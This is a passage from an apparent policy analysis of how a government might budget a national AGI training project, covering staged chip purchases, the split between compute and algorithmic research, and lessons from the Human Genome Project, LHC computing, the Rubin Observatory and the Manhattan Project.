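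The government can postpone the final choice of the run's size until the second chip order. But it has to choose the power supply before it knows how many chips it will need, so it should plan for some spare power. Leicht's figures imply about $50 billion of chips and buildings per gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that computing per watt and computing per dollar improve at roughly the same rate, so that ratio may hold for a few years, although they consider the result very uncertain. The central case would then use about 0.4 gigawatts. One gigawatt would be enough as long as algorithms improved at least 2.2-fold a year or so, or about 1.7-fold if the run could last 200 days.

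The resale values are the weakest assumptions. Sites with power are scarce now, and a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that buyers would take such sites at almost any electricity price. But if a government abandoned its project because AI had disappointed everyone, few companies would want the site or the chips.

### When stages become a liability

Reviews that let a treasury stop a bad project also give a new government the chance to cancel a good one. If each of three reviews carried a 5% chance of cancellation for purely political reasons, the total chance would be 14%. The staged plan saves about $14 billion on chips, so that risk would outweigh the saving if the finished project were worth more than about $100 billion. If it were worth $2 trillion, as in the earlier examples, even an extra 1% chance of cancellation would outweigh the saving. A government could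 still cancel the project after buying chips early, but it would save less money by doing so.

A project that pauses can also lose its place in the queue for turbines. GE Vernova was selling slots for 2030 in February 2026 and for 2031 by July. A project that let its reservation lapse during a budget dispute might therefore get its turbines a year later and at a higher price.

The European Union's AI Gigafactories programme, a plan to support large computing clusters, shows how slowly a public project can move between stages. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, while OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction of the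 gigafactories had not begun.

A legislature can reduce these risks by approving the central budget for all stages at once and writing the conditions for stopping into law. The multiyear contracting authority that the US-China Commission requested would help, because the agency could sign supply contracts that outlast an annual budget. The agency would then use the reviews to decide how many chips to buy, and a political majority that wanted to end the project would have to pass a law.

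## Dividing the budget between compute and algorithmic research

The staged plan relies on algorithms becoming 27 times as efficient in three years, mostly through other developers' work. A government could pay its own researchers to find some of these gains, but that would leave less money for the chips that perform the final run.

### A simple rule for the split

Suppose that efficiency grows as research spending to the power b:

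**effective compute = (budget − research spending) × FLOP per dollar × (research spending)<sup>b</sup>**

The exponent b measures how well research pays. If b is 0.5, quadrupling the research budget doubles efficiency. If b is 1, doubling the research budget is enough. Moving one more dollar from chips to research cuts purchased compute by a fraction 1 ÷ (chip spending) and raises efficiency by a fraction b ÷ (research spending). The best split makes the two equal:

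**research share of the budget = b ÷ (1 + b)**

Algorithmic research gets a third of the budget at b = 0.5 and half at b = 1. For a $27 billion project, that is $9 billion or $13.5 billion.

A small error in the split reduces effective compute only slightly, but a large one can lose more than half of it. If b is 0.5, a government that spends 20% or 50% of the budget on research still gets more than 90% of the effective compute that the best split would give. If b is 1 and the government spends only 10% on research, it gets 36%.

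Nobody has measured b for a national project. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of a similar quantity, the long-run response of progress to research effort, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If b had these values, research's share of the budget would be 55% to 66%. But the estimates describe whole fields of research over many years, and a single project would probably make less progress for the same money.

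Spending trends give a slightly lower figure. OpenAI's compute budget has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, while algorithms have improved about threefold a year. If the growth in spending caused all of that improvement, b would be between 0.8 and 1, and the best research share would be between 44% and 50%. If some of the improvement would have happened anyway, b is lower.

The rule also doesn't account for how long each kind of spending takes to produce results. A government can buy chips in months, but a research programme may need years to produce anything, and extra money may not speed it up. The rule also assumes that research will succeed and that b is the same at every scale, although some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the run.

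For a government that is deciding whether to wait, the most important omission is other people's research. Let W be the amount of outside research, in dollars, whose results the government can use for free. Efficiency then depends on W plus the government's own research, and the best amount to spend becomes:

**research spending = (b × budget − W) ÷ (1 + b)**

If W is larger than b times the budget, the government should do no research of its own. If W is $10 billion over the life of the $27 billion project, the best research budget falls from $9 billion to $2.3 billion at b = 0.5, and from $13.5 billion to $8.5 billion at b = 1. The staged plan's $3 billion for staff and rented chips is near the $2.3 billion figure. W is hard to estimate because leading developers spend far more than $10 billion on research but publish only part of what they learn.

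### Research also uses compute

Most AI research consists of training models to see what works, so research and compute are not the separate purchases the rule assumes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | b that would justify the split |
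|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |

The OpenAI estimate is the least direct. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion of research for 2024. To estimate the cost of the final runs, it assumed that GPT-4.5, the largest, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The two Chinese companies published their R&D spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the compute behind several models. MiniMax's share falls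 to about 12% without its video models.

The last column of the table applies the allocation rule in reverse, and its values are implausible. If b were 9.4, doubling the research budget would make algorithms more than 500 times as efficient. One explanation is that an idea found this year also improves next year's models, while a final run produces only one model. Another is that spending outside the final run includes more than research, such as generating synthetic training data and training models that companies never release.

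Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments, between runs and after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

More recent figures show how companies divide compute between research and customers, but not between experiments and final runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers, after giving R&D a higher share in 2024. Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic also combines training, research and internal use in one figure. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's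 R&D compute in one week of July, and safety work took 6%.

A government that owns its chips faces an easier choice than the rule suggests, because it can use the same chips for experiments before the final run. In the staged plan, half of the chips arrive a year before the final run, and in that year they could perform about 1.8 times as much computation as the 100-day run. Experiments would then use almost two-thirds of the project's computing, although the budget has no separate line for them. That share is still lower than the 77% to 90% of spending in the table.

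### How much compute a discovery takes

If useful discoveries need only small experiments, a government can do research cheaply long before its large machine is ready. For evidence on this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

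Many of the improvements were cheap. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The same computation would cost roughly $100 today on an H100 at $2.40 an hour, running at a quarter of its top speed. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these nine still required a large machine for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading a model across many chips, used negligible FLOP but needed a system about 600 times as fast as the Transformer team's.

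Algorithmic improvements are becoming more expensive to develop. Among those that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP per improvement grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. Both rates exceed the 1.3-fold annual gain in computing per dollar, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Renting the hardware would cost about $3 million.

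Even 36 discoveries at that price would cost only about $100 million. If nine out of ten ideas failed after equally expensive experiments, the total would be about $1 billion, a small part of a national project's budget.

Barnett mainly wanted to test whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

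That conclusion is weaker than it appears from the count, because Barnett gave a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. The costs also leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at large scale. Barnett included only methods found in open models, so discoveries that large companies kept secret are missing. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have found ways to use less compute.

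*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by a University of Chicago group, divides algorithmic advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only when a developer has a lot of compute. The group tested several of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full size. Three methods that work at every scale together cut the compute needed about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods either did not help the small model or made it slightly worse.

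Josephson (2025), a member of the group, estimated in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the gain from compute-dependent advances was 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Josephson suggested that these advances account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only when models grew. Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

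The Transformer is the main example of a compute-dependent advance, but its inventors used very little compute, according to Barnett's figures. Gundlach and colleagues also found that part of its advantage appears in small runs. This evidence supports Josephson's claim about who benefits from the largest advances better than the claim about who can discover them. The classification is also uncertain, because the Chicago group tested only one small size and relied on published papers for the rest.

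Validating ideas requires larger runs, because small trials can mislead. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies perform the largest runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. A national project with 2,000 rented chips could run experiments of that size, but it would still need its large machine to check the most valuable ideas.

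### Whether researchers can replace compute

A government with limited compute might hire more researchers, who could choose better experiments and waste fewer of them. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula, here with both inputs equally important at the start, is:

**research output = [½ × researchers<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × experiment compute<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)**

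If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back progress. The table shows what happens to research output when a project hires more researchers without adding experiment compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times as many researchers | A hundred times as many |
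|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3-fold | 30-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers and compute were substitutes in their basic model but complements in a second model that accounted for the growing size of leading AI models.

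The results differ because the second model in effect measures compute in experiments instead of FLOP. Suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of a frontier run. A company whose experiment compute is five times as large as its frontier run can then run at most 500 informative experiments. If both grow tenfold, the company has ten times as much experiment compute but is still limited to 500 experiments.

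This difference matters for the staged plan. The final run takes 4.4×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so an experiment at 1% of that scale would take 4.4×10<sup>25</sup>. Even at the high speeds Berg and Ho assumed, the team's 2,000 rented chips would need most of a year to run one, while the first half of the purchased chips could do it in two days. If the first model is right, a good team can do useful work on rented chips while the hardware gets cheaper. If the second is right, the government should order that first batch of chips earlier or make it larger, and accept paying more for the hardware.

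The elasticity also affects how much of a research budget should go to staff. Suppose a leading company splits its research budget evenly between staff and experiment compute, and a government has to pay twice as much for equally good researchers. At σ = 0.5, the government should spend 59% of its research budget on staff, because compute is a poor substitute for them. At σ = 2, it should spend 33% on staff and buy more compute.

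A dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and algorithmic research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing more of the research work. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

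Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>**

Labour here includes work done by AI. After adjusting for the likely growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli lowered the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve the objection, because experiments use separate compute.

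Anthropic's accounts make the objection plausible. By Greenblatt's formula, the fivefold rise in its R&D compute spending over a year would by itself double the pace of progress, which is roughly the entire acceleration METR measured. But this overstates the effect, because spending was already growing before the acceleration and new ideas become harder to find.

The formula has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and compute, so a project that followed it would spend 55% of its research budget on labour and 45% on compute, whatever their prices. A government might use that split as a starting point, since the data cannot yet show whether σ is above or below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that human labour could remain scarce if AI agents can help with only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves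 for later work the question of how best to divide compute among all its uses in AI research.

### Discoveries spread and chips do not

A rival can use a discovery while its owner keeps using it, but only one of them can use a chip at a time. Ideas spread through the copying described earlier and, as Denain and Wu note, through publications and rumours.

If followers save on research in this way, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax, one of the companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's answers, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question.

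Leakage matters most to a government that wants to stay ahead. Suppose that its aim is to maximise the ratio of its own effective compute to a rival's, and that a share q of each efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, reaches the rival. The best research share becomes:

**research share = b(1 − q) ÷ [1 + b(1 − q)]**

If b is 1 and half of every gain leaks, the best share of the budget for algorithmic research falls from a half to a third. If b is 0.5, it falls from a third to a fifth. If everything leaks, the government should spend the whole budget on chips. A government that wants a fixed capability and has no rival can ignore this formula, because it loses nothing when others copy its methods.

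Secrecy therefore makes research more valuable to a government in a race. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it withheld parts of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that explaining what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that withholding the material made METR's work harder to check.

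The same secrecy lowers W, the free outside research, so a government that hoped to wait has to do more research itself. Openness can be the better policy for a country that is far behind or works with allies, because outsiders can improve the methods it publishes and share the results.

Discoveries like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, are worth less to a rival with fewer chips. If future advances follow the same pattern, a government with far more compute than its rivals can tolerate some leaks of its research.

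Barnett expected American chip export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, since the chips already there are enough for most experiments. But Josephson expected the controls to slow the discovery of the largest advances without stopping smaller ones. The Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, so a treasury should not count on export controls to keep a rival from making discoveries. The controls are more likely to limit what the rival gains from its discoveries.

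### The split in Leicht's estimate

Leicht's $500 billion plan for a coalition of middle powers allocates $93 billion to staff, company acquisitions and foreign AI agents, and about $325 billion to chips, data centres, energy and rented compute. If the $93 billion counts as research and the $325 billion as compute, the research share is 22%, which would be the best split if b were about 0.29. The estimates above suggest that b is between 0.8 and 1.9, so the plan seems to spend too little on research.

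The split between compute and research looks very different if experiments count as research. If the coalition used its computing for R&D and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, about 90% of the $325 billion would pay for experiments and other work before the final runs. The research share would then be about 92%, compared with 82% under MiniMax's division. Leicht thinks the coalition might need more compute for research than an American company, which would favor the higher figures.

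Leakage could justify spending less on research than the simple rule suggests, but Leicht's coalition would start behind and would gain more from other developers' discoveries than it would lose when its own leaked. The larger risk is that developers become more secretive, as Leicht expected. The coalition would then have to find more of the methods itself, using chips budgeted for final training runs.

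## Public science projects that planned around falling costs

If a government can't count on others to develop cheaper methods, it can fund that work itself before it buys at full scale. The United States did this with the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Physicists planning the computing for large instruments have instead relied on chipmakers to make it cheaper. The Manhattan Project went ahead during World War II without waiting for costs to fall.

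| Project | Rival | Fixed goal? | Who paid to lower the cost | Did the forecast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | None until 1998, then the company Celera | Yes, about 3 billion bases of DNA | Largely the project, with help from instrument makers | Yes for the total cost and end date, but the price per base fell later than planned |
| Large Hadron Collider computing | None | No, the need grew with the data | Commercial chip and disk makers | Only until hardware gains slowed |
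| Rubin Observatory computing | None | Yes, a ten-year survey | Commercial chip and disk makers | Too early to judge |
| Manhattan Project | Germany | Yes, a working bomb | Nobody, since it did not wait for costs to fall | No, it cost about four times the 1942 plan |

### A price trigger for the human genome

Human DNA is a string of about 3 billion chemical units called bases, and sequencing means reading their order. *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council report by a committee of American and European biologists, set out how to pay for sequencing all of it. A skilled laboratory worker could then produce 50,000 to 100,000 finished bases a year. Employing and equipping that worker cost about $100,000 a year, or $1 to $2 per base. Even at $1 per base, the human sequence would have taken 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. Sequencing the DNA of other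 species, which biologists needed to interpret the human sequence, would have doubled the cost.

The committee considered three options: begin large-scale sequencing at once in one or a few big centres, pay for better technology and small pilot projects first, or make no special effort and let ordinary research produce the sequence. It rejected an immediate start because the methods were too slow and expensive. It rejected making no special effort because it expected that the sequence would then take more than 20 years, if it was ever completed.

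The committee recommended $200 million a year for 15 years, in three five-year periods. Mapping, which locates genes and other landmarks along the DNA, would begin immediately because the methods were nearly ready and the maps would be useful in themselves. Large-scale sequencing would come later. In each new period, laboratories were to take on work five times as complex for the same money, an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year. The committee called two successive fivefold gains ambitious and said they would require a major effort to develop the technology.

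The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) turned this advice into a spending plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). The plan started from a price of $2 to $5 per finished base. This was higher than the committee's figure even though sequencing machines had since improved, probably because the agencies counted more of the work of preparing the DNA and checking the results.

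Under the plan, the agencies would not consider sequencing a whole chromosome, or anything else larger than a pilot project, until the cost fell well below 50 cents per base. At 50 cents, the human sequence would cost $1.5 billion, half of the planned 15-year budget. They set 50 cents as a goal for 1995 and promised to review the cost then. Until that review, the pilots would sequence only about 10 million bases of human DNA, or 0.3% of the total. *Human Genome Research*, a later government account, explains that the methods of 1990 could have sequenced the whole genome, but would have cost too much and taken too long.

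| Date | Cost per finished base | Cost of 3 billion bases at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $1 to $2 | $3 billion to $6 billion |
| 1990 | $2 to $5 | $6 billion to $15 billion |
| October 1998 | About $0.50 | About $1.5 billion |
| November 2002 | Under $0.09 | Under $270 million |

From 1990 to 2002 the price of sequencing fell at least 22-fold, and perhaps more than 55-fold. That is 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, close to the committee's assumption. But the price was still about 50 cents in 1998, three years after the target date for reaching that level. From 1998 to 2002, when laboratories were sequencing on a large scale, it fell about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year before. Some of the saving therefore came from doing the work, and a government that delayed the work until prices fell might have waited a long time.

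Money also arrived more slowly than planned. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows that annual American spending was $135 million in 1991 and did not pass $200 million until 1995. By the end of the 1998 budget year, the two agencies had spent $1.9 billion, 49% of their eventual total, while laboratories worldwide had finished only about 6% of the human sequence. The project had been paying for maps, staff training, work on the DNA of simpler organisms and cheaper methods, so it would have looked like a failure if judged only by the number of bases sequenced.

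It is uncertain how much of the price fall the project caused. Teams at the California Institute of Technology, DuPont and a European laboratory were already automating the reading of DNA in 1987, and a Japanese group aimed for 20 cents per base, not counting the substantial cost of preparing the DNA. Some of these improvements would have come anyway. But the public project was a large and predictable customer for them, and it paid for research into new methods for a decade.

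### Celera and the earlier deadline

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced private backing for a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence most of the human genome in three years. Venter promised to finish faster and for less money than the public project, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Sulston (2002), who headed the main British sequencing centre, recalls in his memoir *The Common Thread* that the leaders of the public project were in "various stages of shock, anger and despair."

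Four months later, the public project planned to finish the sequence by the end of 2003, two years early, and to produce a less accurate "working draft" by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft deadline up to the spring of 2000. Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000.

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the NIH branch responsible for the work, attributed the change to better technology and a year and a half of planning, not to Celera, in *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998). The planning began well before Venter's announcement, so some acceleration was probably coming anyway. At the time, The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* instead presented the draft as a response to the company, which was aiming for roughly the same date. On the second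 change, Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported that the project's leaders credited efficient pilot projects, while some researchers credited the race with Celera.

American spending on the Human Genome Project grew about 11% a year in the three years before Celera's announcement and 9% a year in the three years after it. Those figures leave out the British charity that funded Sulston's centre, the Wellcome Trust, which did increase its support. The American agencies responded to Celera by changing the order of the work rather than by spending much faster. They produced a rough version of nearly the whole genome before finishing any large part of it. A rough draft came sooner than a finished one, and it was enough to keep Celera from being the only owner of a human sequence.

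Unlike the preemption described earlier, this response did not require buying before costs had fallen, so a treasury could copy it. The public laboratories were ready, so much of the response consisted of redefining the first result. A project that had spent the previous decade waiting would have had no maps or trained staff, and no result to bring forward.

Celera competed with the public project but also built on its work. It entered after the public agencies had spent about half of their money, and NHGRI's *1998*, a page of the institute's online history, notes that the company used many resources the public project had created. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, critics argued that Celera could not have finished in three years without the public data. The public project released its sequence within 24 hours, which helped Celera but also limited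 what the company could keep to itself.

### What the sequence finally cost

Congress expected the Human Genome Project to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and to finish by the end of 2005. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project*, it cost $2.7 billion and finished in April 2003, about two and a half years early. The yearly budgets total $3.8 billion before adjusting for inflation. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* describes the $2.7 billion as the cost to NIH, but NIH's budgets total only $2.8 billion before adjusting for inflation, so the figure more plausibly covers both NIH and the Department of Energy.

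The forecast was fairly easy to meet, although few large public projects come in 10% under budget. The planners had fixed the yearly sum and left themselves free to adjust the work, and they revised the goals in 1993 and 1998 as they learned what the methods could do. A project funded this way is unlikely to overrun its budget, because any shortfall leads to less work or a later finish. In this case the technology improved enough that the project delivered more than planned.

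Sequencing accounted for a small part of the Human Genome Project's total cost. Pihl-Carey, writing in the trade press, put the cost of the working draft at about $300 million worldwide. At the 2002 price, a country that had waited could have bought a finished human sequence for under $270 million, a tenth of what the project cost, or downloaded one for free. Both options were available because other funders had already spent the remaining nine-tenths.

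### Computing for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produces far more data than one computing centre can handle, so CERN shares the work with centres around the world. Computers became cheaper every year and, apart from testing, were of little use before the data arrived, so CERN and its partners left most purchases until shortly before the collider started. The start slipped from the original target of 2005 to 2008, and a fault then delayed the first collisions until late 2009. Processors bought for a 2005 start would have been obsolete before they had processed much collision data.

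Once the collider was running, the countries that paid for the computing kept their budgets roughly flat and relied on better hardware for growth. Planners commonly assumed that the same money would buy about 20% more processing capacity each year, with a somewhat smaller gain in disk space. Improvement slowed in the later 2010s, and plans for the collider's next upgrade are based on annual gains of 10% to 20%.

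The difference compounds as it does in an AGI budget, but more slowly. After ten years, a fixed yearly sum buys 6.2 times as much capacity if the annual gain is 20%, and 2.6 times as much if it is 10%. Because gains from chipmakers had shrunk and the upgrade will greatly increase the amount of data, the laboratories had to pay for algorithmic gains of their own. Physicists rewrote software to run on graphics chips, stored less data for each collision and looked for ways to simulate collisions with less computing.

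No rival could collect the collider's data, so waiting to buy computers carried little risk. But each improvement to the accelerator increased the amount of computing the experiments needed, and their plans depended on how fast that need grew and how fast computing got cheaper.

### Computing for the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. Its computing need is easier to predict than the collider's. Roughly once a year, the observatory will reprocess every image taken since the survey began, so the tenth round will cover ten times as much data as the first.

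With no improvement in hardware, the final round would cost ten times as much as the first. With the 20% annual improvement that the collider planners assumed, it would cost about 1.9 times as much, and with 10%, about 4.2 times. These figures ignore storage and assume that the software stays the same. Buying all the computers at the start would make no sense, since most of them would sit idle for years. But an observatory that budgeted for 20% and got 10% would pay more than twice what it had planned for the last round. It could not easily shrink the job, because leaving out old images would defeat the purpose of the survey.

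### Paying for every method at once

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a national AGI effort, but its planners put speed first and did not plan around falling costs. In 1942 they had several possible ways to make material for a bomb and did not know which would work. They could separate the rare form of uranium with large magnets, by pushing uranium gas through fine barriers, or by spinning the gas in centrifuges. They could also turn ordinary uranium into plutonium in a nuclear reactor. Testing these methods one after another would have been cheaper, but the Allies feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project therefore dropped the centrifuges and built the rest at the same time, adding another uranium process in 1944.

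Suppose that four methods cost the same and each has an even chance of working, independently of the others. Funding one gives a 50% chance of success, while funding all four at once gives 94% at four times the price. Trying them one at a time until one works also gives 94% and costs less than the price of two methods on average, but may take four times as long. Funding all four at once is therefore worth the extra money only if the time saved is worth that much.

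Some of the duplication proved justified, because a project with a single path would have failed or lost a year or more. Work on the gas-diffusion plant began before engineers had a working barrier, and the magnets finished enriching material that the other processes had partly enriched. In July 1944 the scientists had to abandon their simplest design for a plutonium bomb for a harder one they had been studying in parallel.

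The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, compared with about $500 million in the plan sent to President Roosevelt in December 1942. Most of the money went to the plants that made the fissile material. The government built magnets to enrich uranium before it knew which method would be cheapest, and it shut most of them down after the war because gaseous diffusion cost less.

The German threat was also much smaller than the Allies believed. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but Allied intelligence found firm evidence of this only in late 1944, when most of the plants had already been built. The Manhattan Project continued, with Japan as the target. In the terms of the earlier waiting formula, the planners had acted on a high hazard when the true one was low, though they could not have known this in 1942. A government that pays a premium to beat a rival should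 also pay for good intelligence about it, and should decide beforehand what it will do if the rival turns out not to be racing.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

The genome planners knew they had 3 billion bases to read, and the only large unknown was the price of each. For AGI, the amount of computation needed is also unknown, as the spread of Cotra's anchors showed. A price trigger can still work for an AGI project, but only if it is based on the price of computing. A rule such as "begin when an AGI costs $50 billion" is unusable if nobody can tell when the cost has fallen that far.

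The genome project's prices also fell more slowly, at 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, so postponing a purchase by a year saved 23% to 29%, compared with 74% for a training run at the threefold rate. If the measured rates continue and apply to AGI, price alone is a much stronger reason to delay spending on AGI than on any of these projects.

Another difference is who leads the spending. NIH and DOE could reasonably expect $200 million a year to change the course of sequencing technology, because few others were spending on that scale. AI companies already spend far more than that, which makes free-riding more attractive to the government than it was in 1988. The government also has less say over whether the results become public, whereas the genome project could promise open data because it produced the data itself.

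A final AI training run is also harder to divide than genome sequencing was. The National Research Council's committee advised against a single large centre and noted that, unlike many physics projects of its size, mapping and sequencing could be split among laboratories. Each could take part of a chromosome, and a failure in one would do little harm to the others. Experiments on algorithms can be spread out similarly. But a final training run, at least as developers now do it, needs a very large number of chips working together, so a government cannot complete 6% of it, check the price and buy the rest later.

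Finally, losing the genome race would have done limited harm. If Celera had finished alone, researchers might have paid for access to the sequence for some years, but the public laboratories could still have read the same DNA and published it. Losing the race for the atomic bomb to Germany would have been far worse. What a rival could do with AGI in the months before anyone else had it therefore determines whether a project should plan around falling costs, as the biologists did, or spend without waiting, as the wartime engineers did. The cost records of the two earlier projects can't show how much a rival could do in that time.
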